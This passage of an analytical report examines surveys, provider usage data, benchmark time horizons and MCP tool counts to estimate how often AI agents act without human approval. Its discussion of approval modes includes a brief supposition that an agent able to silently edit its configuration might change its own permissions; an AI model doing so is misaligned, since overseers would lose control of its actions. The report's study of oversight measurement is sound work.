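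But the formula covers only chance variation in random samples, and VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two waves also contained different people. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. This shift can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the two groups of volunteers could still have contributed to the fall, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for those.

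The June results show how much the total depends on the base. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, 34% of 157 respondents already allowed unreviewed changes, 33% were building towards allowing them and 22% ruled them out. The remaining 11% presumably had no autonomous agents or didn't know. VentureBeat reported the first two groups together as 66%, compared with 75% in July. If all of the remaining 11% had no agents, however, the June total on July's base would be about 74%, almost the same as July's.

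Using all respondents in both months also makes it possible to separate practice from plans:

| Share of all respondents | June | August | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 34% | 27% | −7 points | 10 points |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% | −13 points | 10 points |

In VentureBeat's data, the fall in plans to run AI without human review is larger than the margin of error, but the fall in actual use without review is not. The data are therefore better evidence that organisations became more cautious about the future than that they reinstated human review.

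The question is useful for estimating the joint share, but narrow. It comes close to the loose test for missing approval, since at least one kind of action goes ahead without a person approving it. But it counts organisations instead of deployments, covers only changes to live systems, and leaves out memory and delegation.

### The survey of 3,600 decision-makers

A much larger survey appears to show that unsupervised AI is already normal. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported in November that more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers say their teams' AI can act alone. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue in North America, Asia Pacific and Japan, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The article doesn't name a sponsor, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology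 consultancy, on the findings, which suggests that Avanade paid for the work.

With 3,600 respondents, the margin of error for a random sample would be under two percentage points. The figure is weak because it combines AI that acts "within defined rules without routine review" with AI that completes whole processes with no human approval. The first description fits an email filter, and also the refund assistant if the shop lets it pay refunds of up to €20 alone and has a clerk approve larger ones. Only the second description comes close to the strict test for missing approval, and Pogorelec gives no separate figure for it.

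The survey also covered five categories of AI. The share was 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents, 54% for generative tools, and 56% each for predictive analytics, language processing and robotic process automation (software that repeats scripted steps in office programs). Many systems in these categories are not agents. For example, a forecasting model that updates itself every night without review would count, even if it has no tools and takes no action. The figures are similar for very different technologies, so respondents may have been giving a general view of their company's AI.

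HFS Research's 7% is compatible with these results. A bank that let a chatbot reset passwords without review, but let no AI act alone on loans, would count towards the 59% but not the 7%.

### KPMG's deployment figures

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, runs a quarterly survey of leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Its figure for agent deployment has fluctuated too much to be a simple record of adoption. According to KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), the share of organisations that had deployed at least some agents rose from 11% to 42% in two quarters. It fell to 26% in the next quarter, the last of 2025, then rose to 54% in early 2026.

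KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) attributes the fall partly to leaders adopting stricter definitions of a true agent. If so, companies may have changed only which systems they called agents. The same page gives the sample as 130 people, although its data tables add up to 305 responses. Even with 130 respondents in each quarter, the 16-point fall exceeds the margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is also hard to believe that many large companies removed their agents in one quarter and reinstalled them in the next. A change in definitions or in the kind of respondent is more plausible.

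KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) leaves out the fall. It describes a rise from 12% to 33% to 54%, omitting the 42% and the 26%. It also dates the early figures to 2024, whereas the September 2025 release dates the 11% to early 2025. Anyone fitting a growth curve to KPMG's figures should take each one from the release that first reported it.

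"Deployment" also covers companies at different stages. The slides in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) divide the 54% into 40% that are scaling or deploying agents, 9% that are orchestrating several, and 6% that are still developing multi-agent systems. Systems still in development don't belong in a count of deployed agents.

The 9% is closer to the joint share because it involves several agents. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that it doubled to 18% in the second quarter, while total deployment fell slightly to 53%. The two quarters had 237 and 204 respondents, so the margin of error for the change is about six points and the rise is probably more than noise. But orchestration can mean that a manager connected three agents in a fixed order, with a person approving each stage and no agent choosing to delegate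 to another. The global version of the survey, KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), puts orchestration at 27% across 20 countries in the first quarter, three times the US figure for the same period. This gap casts further doubt on how respondents understood the term.

Blake (2026) reported in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* that 62% of large companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter, up from 53%. If about 200 people answered in each quarter, the margin of error on the change is nearly ten points, so the nine-point increase could be due to chance.

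KPMG's figures on supervision need even more care. In the first quarter of 2026, 57% of respondents described their approach to agent risk as "human-in-the-loop", which KPMG's slides define as a person validating outputs without overseeing each action or decision. These companies may well have agents that run without a person approving each action, although many readers would take "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person approves what the agent does.

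### Why the results seem to disagree

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Builders of 60 deployed agents, 2025 | Agents that run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% |
| Plumb | About 118 organisations with autonomous agents, August 2026 | Organisations that already allow some unreviewed changes | 32% |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 managers, reported November 2026 | Managers whose AI acts within rules without routine review, or without approval | 54–59% |
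| KPMG | 204 leaders of large US companies, April–May 2026 | Companies deploying agents, supervised or not | 53% |
| HFS Research | 505 executives, 2026 | Companies running AI with high autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |

Each row counts something different, so all five results could be true at once. Adoption can also rise while willingness to remove the reviewer falls. Suppose 53 of 100 companies have agents and 75% of those allow or plan unreviewed changes, which makes about 40 companies. If 62 companies later have agents but only 56% of those allow or plan such changes, the number falls to about 35. The percentages come from KPMG and VentureBeat, whose samples differ, so this example only illustrates how both trends could occur together.

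Even similarly worded surveys can produce different adoption rates. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier but well below KPMG's 53% for companies of similar size. "Scaling" is a higher bar than "deploying", and McKinsey's survey is global. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%, so figures for large companies are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

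### Official statistics

Official surveys represent ordinary businesses much better, but they mostly ask about AI in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is nationally representative and runs every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind. KPMG's figure for agents alone was over 50% in the same months because its survey covers only very large companies.

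*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that uses a special supplement to the same survey, shows the effect of company size within a single dataset. Around the turn of 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Both figures are correct because one counts firms and the other counts workers, just as deployments and tool calls are different units.

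The supplement covers AI and generative AI across business functions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*, and the published headline figures do not separate agents from other AI. That could change, because the bureau has proposed new questions on AI's economic effects and, as Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports, opened a further 30 days of public comment in September. Adding one question about agents and one about approval would provide data from a random sample, which commercial surveys lack.

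The share of businesses using agents may be low outside large companies. Spicy Advisory, a consultancy, reports that about 7% of UK businesses that already use AI use agentic AI, a figure apparently taken from a survey by the government's technology department. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports a separate official estimate that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees now use AI. If the 7% applied to them, about 2.5% of businesses that size would have agents, far below the figures for billion-dollar companies. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys cover different businesses.

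Even official surveys can change their questions, which makes results harder to compare over time. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only in its accounts department could now answer yes where before it might have answered no. An increase across that date therefore reflects both new adoption and the broader question.

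According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the AI use that firms expected with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. By late 2025 their expectations were close, with just over 20% expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. Answers about plans can therefore be a useful leading indicator once checked against later practice. Nobody has yet checked plans to remove human review in this way, and they may be harder to carry out than plans to start using AI. VentureBeat's June respondents gave themselves until mid-2027, so a survey then could show how many went ahead.

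### Questions for a repeated survey

A useful survey would ask about a single agent and what it did in a recent week. The person answering should be whoever controls that agent's settings, with the settings or logs open. The following questions would cover the joint share:

1. How many agents in real use at your organisation can change something outside themselves, such as a file, a customer record or a payment? List them, and answer the remaining questions about the one whose name comes first in the alphabet.
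2. In the past week, did this agent use information that it had saved itself in an earlier session for a new task?
3. Did it hand a task to another agent with its own tools? If so, does it direct that agent?
4. Which kinds of action did it take before a person had approved them: all, some or none?
5. In how many of the sessions in which it took an action were the conditions in questions 2, 3 and 4 all present: none, up to half, or more than half?
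6. Were these answers different three months ago? If so, which setting changed?
7. Do you plan to change any of these settings in the next six months? Which ones?
8. Did you check the settings or logs, or answer from memory?

Choosing the agent alphabetically stops respondents from picking their most impressive one. But it also gives a company with one agent as much influence as a company with fifty, so the analyst should weight each answer by the number of agents reported in question 1. Every question needs a "don't know" option, and the results should show how many people chose it. Plans belong only in question 7 and should not count toward the joint share.

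Surveying the same deployments again makes change much easier to detect. Suppose the joint share rises from 10% to 15%. Two separate random samples would need about 330 deployments each to measure the change with a margin of error of five points. If interviewers return to the same deployments and find that 6% have become autonomous and 1% have gone back, just over 100 are enough, because differences between two groups of respondents no longer add noise. Each wave also needs some newly chosen deployments, since a fixed group would miss every agent that companies install after the first wave.

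If the wording of a question has to change, the survey organisation should ask a random half of respondents the old question and the other half the new one for one wave. The difference between the halves shows how much of any change in the results comes from the wording. KPMG could have used this method to test whether its figure fell from 42% to 26% because of a stricter idea of what an agent is.

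## Reading usage data from AI providers

Usage records show what people did with an agent without relying, as surveys do, on people's memory and how they understand the question. AI providers hold most of these records. How much a provider can see depends on whether customers use its finished product or only its model.

If the online shop had built its refund assistant on Anthropic's API, the interface developers' software uses to call a model, Anthropic would receive a separate request at each step. Each request would include the shop's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and the model might reply with a call to the order-lookup tool. Anthropic would not see the clerk approve the refund in the shop's own software. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so there it can also record whether the user has turned on auto-approve, how long the agent works and when the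 user interrupts.

The company's February 2026 study uses both Claude Code and API records. The results can't be combined into a single share because the Claude Code figures count sessions and turns, while the API figures count individual tool calls.

### How long Claude Code works without stopping

In Anthropic's study, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes the task, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January.

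A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns, so long turns make up a much larger share of the agent's running time than of its turns. But turn length is only loosely related to human approval. Permission prompts don't end a turn, so a long turn may include several approvals. With auto-approve on, even a ten-second turn can delete a folder without anyone agreeing to it. Turn length also depends on the model's speed, as agent-hours do.

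Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an outside check using activity records from Claude Code. Jellyfish sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams. The median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile for turns stayed between 70 and 100 minutes in spring 2026. With the newer Opus 4.7, it passed 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, then settled near 90 by late April.

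The two companies' figures can't be combined to show a rise from 45 minutes to 90. Jellyfish counts all the time between one human input and the next, including periods when the agent was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build, and another ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing. The two companies' data also come from different groups of users.

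Jellyfish reports the share of each turn's time in which a person was involved. That share was at most 30% in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of the shortest nine-tenths of turns. Much of this difference may come from dividing by the length of the turn. A person who spends one minute writing an instruction is involved for half the time if the agent then works for one minute, but for about 1% of the time if it works for 90 minutes, even though they may have supervised both turns in the same way.

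### Auto-approve and experience

The study's most useful figure for the joint share is how often people run Claude Code in full auto-approve. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A full auto-approve session meets the strict test for missing approval as soon as the agent changes anything.

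The 20% and 40% figures compare people with different amounts of experience during the same few months, so it would be wrong to report that auto-approve doubled over time.

Anthropic's curve of auto-approve use by number of sessions may not show how one person's habits change. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had started at least five a day on average. These heavy users may have used auto-approve more than others from the beginning. Some of the difference may also reflect people discovering the setting, since Claude Code requires manual approval by default. Tracking the same users from their first session would show how much of the difference comes from people changing their habits.

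Users with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupt about 9%. The reasons for interrupting weaken Anthropic's interpretation of the higher rate as active monitoring, because an interruption shows that the user was present but often not that they had caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

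People who turn on auto-approve can still supervise the agent in other ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners respond to permission requests, cites interviews in which researchers identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The auto-approve rate doesn't measure how often people plan the work with the agent or read its changes afterwards.

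The auto-approve and interruption figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, such as a script that starts Claude Code every night. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also excludes them, and describes them as a substantial share of activity. Usually nobody is there to approve actions in these sessions, so interactive figures probably understate how often approval is missing. If 30% of interactive sessions used auto-approve, and a quarter of all sessions were non-interactive and ran without approval, the share of all sessions without approval would be 47.5%.

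### How growth hides change

An overall auto-approve rate can fall even when every group of users auto-approves more often. In the invented figures below, new and experienced users start with equal numbers of sessions. Both groups then use auto-approve a tenth more often, but so many people join that new users, who use it less than experienced users, account for 80% of sessions.

| | New users' share of sessions | Auto-approve rate, new users | Auto-approve rate, experienced users | Overall rate |
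|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| After rapid growth | 80% | 22% | 44% | 26.4% |
| After growth slows | 50% | 22% | 44% | 33% |

The overall auto-approve rate is *wn* + (1 − *w*)*e*, where *w* is new users' share of sessions, *n* is their auto-approve rate and *e* is the rate among experienced users. If the mix of users had not changed, the new rates would have produced an overall rate of 33%. The change in behaviour therefore added 3 points, and the change in mix subtracted 6.6.

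The last row matters most for a forecast. When growth slows and newcomers gain experience, the overall rate rises from 26.4% to 33%, although neither group's rate has changed. An analyst who had read the earlier fall as a sign of caution would not expect this rise.

Real products have grown fast enough for this to happen. Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks at the start of 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, so at least four-fifths of June's active users were not active in January.

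Growth affects the longest turns in a similar way. If new users double the number of turns but add no long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the same turns as the longest 0.2% of the original users' turns. The 99.9th percentile then drops to the old 99.8th, even though the original users' turns are as long as before. Claude Code's larger user base could have contributed to the decline after mid-January in this way. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

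A provider could remove most of the problem by publishing the auto-approve rate and share of sessions every month for fixed bands of user experience, such as under 50 sessions, 50 to 750, and over 750. Anyone could then recalculate the overall rate with the mix of users held constant.

### What the labels on API tool calls mean

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Its researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude read and label each call, along with the instructions and conversation around it. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

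With nearly a million calls, the margin of error from sampling is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but labelling errors are probably much larger. Anthropic checked Claude's labels and found that those marking no human involvement were nearly always right, though some marked involvement where there was none. This mistake is easy to make because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering it. For example, when an agent screens customers' messages for abuse, every call includes text written by a customer, but the customers don't steer the agent.

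This is why Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Suppose Claude wrongly detects a person in a fraction *f* of the calls without one, and never misses a person who is there. The true share of calls with a person is then (0.73 − *f*) / (1 − *f*). If *f* is 10%, the true share is 70%, and if *f* is 30%, it is 61%.

Claude can also undercount human involvement because it can't see approvals that people give in a customer's own software. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the requests. It also doesn't measure approval, since a person can be involved "in some way" by correcting the agent after it has acted. The remaining 27% is a reasonable minimum for the share of calls with nobody visibly in control, but it can't be converted into a share of deployments.

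The 0.8% figure is low partly because it is a share of all calls, including those that only read information. The refund assistant makes three lookups for every payment. If the whole sample followed that pattern, irreversible actions would make up 3.2% of the calls that change something. But an irreversible action need not be disastrous; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Some of the highest autonomy scores went to routine work. Automatic checks that a computer system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier, at 4.4, but scored only 3.2 for autonomy. Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for measuring a single action. It published averages for groups of similar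 calls and left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare but highly autonomous deployment would not appear in the results.

If Anthropic repeats the study, it should use the same model to label both the old and new samples. Otherwise, a difference in how strictly two models label could look like a change in how people use agents.

### What counts as delegation in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. The edition with data up to early June 2026 includes two measures of how much work people delegate to Claude, and neither measures approval.

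The index counts a conversation as "automation" if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. This includes directive requests, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then a more casual version. The category describes how a person and Claude divide the work, not what Claude may do without consent. A translation in a chat window counts as automation even though there is no action to approve. A coding session might also count if a programmer gives one instruction and then approves twelve file edits one by one. An hour-long design discussion between a programmer and Claude may not count, even if auto-approve is on and Claude changes files throughout. A rise in automation would therefore not be evidence that approval had become less common.

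The other measure rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high. On average, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Among conversations that used the same model, Claude Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, so delegation could increase simply because people move from a chat window to an agent.

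Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. The questions covered work and expectations, but the same method could address the main weakness of surveys on approval by showing whether people who report checking an agent's actions have auto-approve switched on. The responses would need weighting, since about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

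Counting actions requires less interpretation than rating autonomy. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, the study that Osmani cites on planning and execution decisions, covers October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The average was about five for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 12 for apparent experts. These counts roughly indicate how much work it would take to approve every action, but not how often people did so. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. An unapproved mistake in this work can do more damage than one in a draft because it may reach a live system.

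### Users, tokens and agent-hours at OpenAI

In OpenAI's data, Codex's share of use depends strongly on whether users or tokens are counted. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), summarising findings by Johnston and colleagues, reports that around 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. Yet Codex produced 63% of those organisations' output tokens. Its share of tokens was 16.5% among individual users and 99.8% among OpenAI's own employees. The employees have hardly any limits on cost or access and receive a lot of training, so their figure suggests how far use could go but is a poor guide to ordinary companies.

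Codex's share of tokens also does not equal the share produced by agents. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Some Codex use is therefore plain conversation, and some ChatGPT use involves an agent. Johnston and colleagues also found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, but those agents may have been working on separate tasks.

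OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile of daily use regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex turns in a day. Even spread over 24 hours, that requires an average of more than two and a half agents running at once. Total agent-hours show how much work one person can set in motion, but they don't measure autonomy, because agents that ask before every command could reach the same total as agents that never ask.

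Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only their own traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, can calculate across providers what share of tokens belongs to requests that lead to a tool call. That share depends heavily on the length of conversations, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation at each step. If the refund assistant starts with 2,000 tokens and each tool result adds 500, its four calls take 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens of input, or 11,000 in total. A longer refund policy would increase the tool-calling share without any extra calls or change in approval.

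### Deployment overhang and METR's task lengths

Anthropic's loose comparison between METR's task lengths and Claude Code's turns can't show how large the deployment overhang is.

METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Jellyfish mistakes this for an agent's running time when it infers from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on one task by the end of 2026.

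According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent works five times as fast, it finishes a five-hour task in one hour, so the apparent gap between METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code's 45-minute turns would shrink to about 15 minutes. Even that comparison would be unsound, because agents in METR's tests have no user to consult and their mistakes have no real consequences. Many Claude Code turns may also be short because the request was small.

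METR's estimates have since risen far above five hours and become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, the update adds much longer tasks and finds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. It also finds that the length of work models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the same article.

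The speed of that growth is better established than the current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

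Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks also greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on benchmarks with internal figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The benchmark lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark lengths from scores on another index rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. If the gap is anywhere near as large as Naam calculates, much of the apparent overhang is a sensible response to agents that would often fail.

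A fairer comparison would express both sides in human time. OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that users give Codex. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes rose to 80.6%, and the share for more than an hour rose to 70.2%. These shares can grow just because people use Codex more. If 1% of requests would take a person over an hour, someone who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. The share of requests above each length, with the success rate for each, would be more informative.

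The steady growth of Claude Code's longest turns across model releases is still the best evidence for an overhang. Jellyfish's records complicate this by showing a jump in the longest turns during the early adoption of Opus 4.7. But those turns fell back to the previous model's range within weeks, which looks more like experimentation than a lasting effect of greater capability. An overhang probably exists, but nobody can yet express its size in hours.

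### Changes in default approval settings

An overhang can shrink suddenly if a company changes its product's default settings, because everyone who has kept the defaults switches at once. Providers are also adding modes between manual approval and full auto-approve.

In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, introduced a mode called Auto-review. A separate classifier agent reviews the coding agent's actions, so that the coding agent can act freely when little is at stake and slows down before crossing a meaningful boundary. Cursor says it added the mode because people stop reading permission prompts after seeing too many. Like Codex's reviewer agent, the classifier does not provide per-action approval. If such a mode asks the user about some kinds of action and lets others through, it passes the loose test for missing approval.

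Adding a mode like this can make a time series misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions run in full auto-approve and the other 70 wait for a person to approve each action. The company then adds a classifier mode, and 20 of the auto-approve sessions and 40 of the manual ones switch to it. The share of sessions in which at least some actions go ahead without a person rises from 30% to 70%. But the share in full auto-approve falls from 30% to 10%, which on its own would suggest that users had become more cautious.

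The name of a setting can also mislead. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use agents to run computing workflows. Its default level is "approve", and its developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot", the level at which agents never ask for confirmation. The agent needs confirmation before it submits a workflow or changes files outside the user's project folders, but it can edit files inside those folders without asking. The "approve" level therefore still passes the loose test for missing approval. The developers kept the prompt for other files partly because an agent that could silently edit its own configuration might change its own permissions.

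An analyst should record the date of every change in defaults and list what each mode allows without a person's consent. It also helps to separate accounts that have never changed their approval settings from those that have. If the share of use that runs without approval jumps among untouched accounts on the day of a release, the provider made that decision for its users. A gradual rise among the other accounts is better evidence that people are choosing to give agents more autonomy.

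## Counting the tools that agents install

Outsiders see only the usage figures that AI providers choose to publish. Tools are easier to observe because many developers release them openly on the web. Counting them shows what people are equipping agents to do, but not how often the agents do it or whether anyone approves.

### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Before MCP, a developer who wanted agents to use a payment service had to write a separate connection for each agent. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a common standard. The payment company can now write a single MCP server that any agent can use if its software supports MCP.

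Suppose the online shop adds the payment company's server to its refund assistant. The assistant's software requests the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, required inputs and a description in ordinary language, such as "sends money back to a customer". The software passes this list to the model. To pay a refund, the model writes a tool call with the order number and the amount. The software forwards the call, and the server makes the payment and returns the result. Any approval happens in the assistant's software before it forwards the call, so the server receives the same request whether or not a clerk approved it.

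A local MCP server is a package that runs on the user's computer. Users usually download it from npm or PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. A remote server is a web service that agents reach over the internet. Both kinds leave public records. Developers publish source code on GitHub and list their servers in registries, npm and PyPI release download counts, and many remote servers provide a list of their tools to anyone who requests it. Because developers write tool descriptions for a model to read, a researcher can have a model sort the tools without running any of them.

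### How Stein counted 177,436 tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, used these traces to study tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The servers came from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the documentation and discard anything that was not a working description of a server and its tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools between them.

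The model then sorted each tool into one of three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools do things such as editing a file or sending an email. The model also labelled each server as narrow, if it gives access to one service, or general-purpose, if it lets an agent control a browser, run any code or operate a whole computer.

To check the labels, people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning classified samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels and 72% of the generality labels. Stein also measured agreement among the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.7 for perception, reasoning and action but only 0.3 for generality,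 so the experts often disagreed about what a general-purpose server is.

Stein estimated use by matching servers to monthly download counts from npm and PyPI. This worked for 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, so every result about downloads comes from those servers.

### What the counts show

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
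| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Published servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI co-authorship | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The rise in action tools is the largest change in download shares. Its starting point is slightly uncertain, as Stein's shorter summary for the institute gives 24% instead of 27%. Monthly downloads were also low at first, at about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million by February 2026. Even so, a rise of almost 40 points is too large to come from random labelling errors, which tend to make a trend look smaller.

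The change came mainly from which tools people install. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, and the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21% throughout. Among servers released by registered companies, the action-tool share of downloads rose even faster, from 21% to 71%. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is weaker evidence because it depends on the label that raters found hardest to apply.

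The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold. Unless the average number of tools per server changed a lot, payments hardly grew as a share of what developers publish. The 1,578 payment servers may also include some that can't move money. Stein describes them as able to execute payments, but labels the chart of the same figures as servers with any payment tools, and the rating scale behind it includes servers that can only display invoices.

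Software development and other IT work account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes of each tool's work from a US Department of Labor survey in which people rate how much their decisions affect others. Most action tools are for medium-stakes jobs such as computer administration, though finance has more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. In other high-stakes jobs, tools usually do the less critical tasks. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

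To measure AI co-authorship, Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's first month, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. This method caught only 24 of the 85 projects in a sample whose documentation a commercial detector flagged as largely written by AI. Coding agents often sign their work automatically, but code copied from a chatbot leaves no trace, so part of the rise from 6% to 62% could come from programmers switching from chatbots to agents.

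Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that date and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server that began with lookup tools and added payments six months later counts as if it had offered payments from the start. This makes the early figures too high and may hide part of the move towards action.

### Why more action tools need not mean more autonomy

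Stein explains that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it has, so the rise from 27% to 65% does not show a rise in autonomy.

Suppose the payment company's server has ten tools, three that look things up and seven that change something. The shop's assistant uses only the tool that looks up payments, which it calls 500 times a day. The download records show one installation. Stein counts each download of a server as a download of every tool on it, so this installation counts as ten tool downloads, seven of them for action tools. The measured action share is 70%, although none of the assistant's calls changes anything. If the shop later lets the assistant pay refunds on auto-approve, the measured share will still be 70%.

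In general, if server *i* has *dᵢ* downloads and *tᵢ* tools, of which *aᵢ* are action tools, the action share is:

Σ *dᵢaᵢ* / Σ *dᵢtᵢ*

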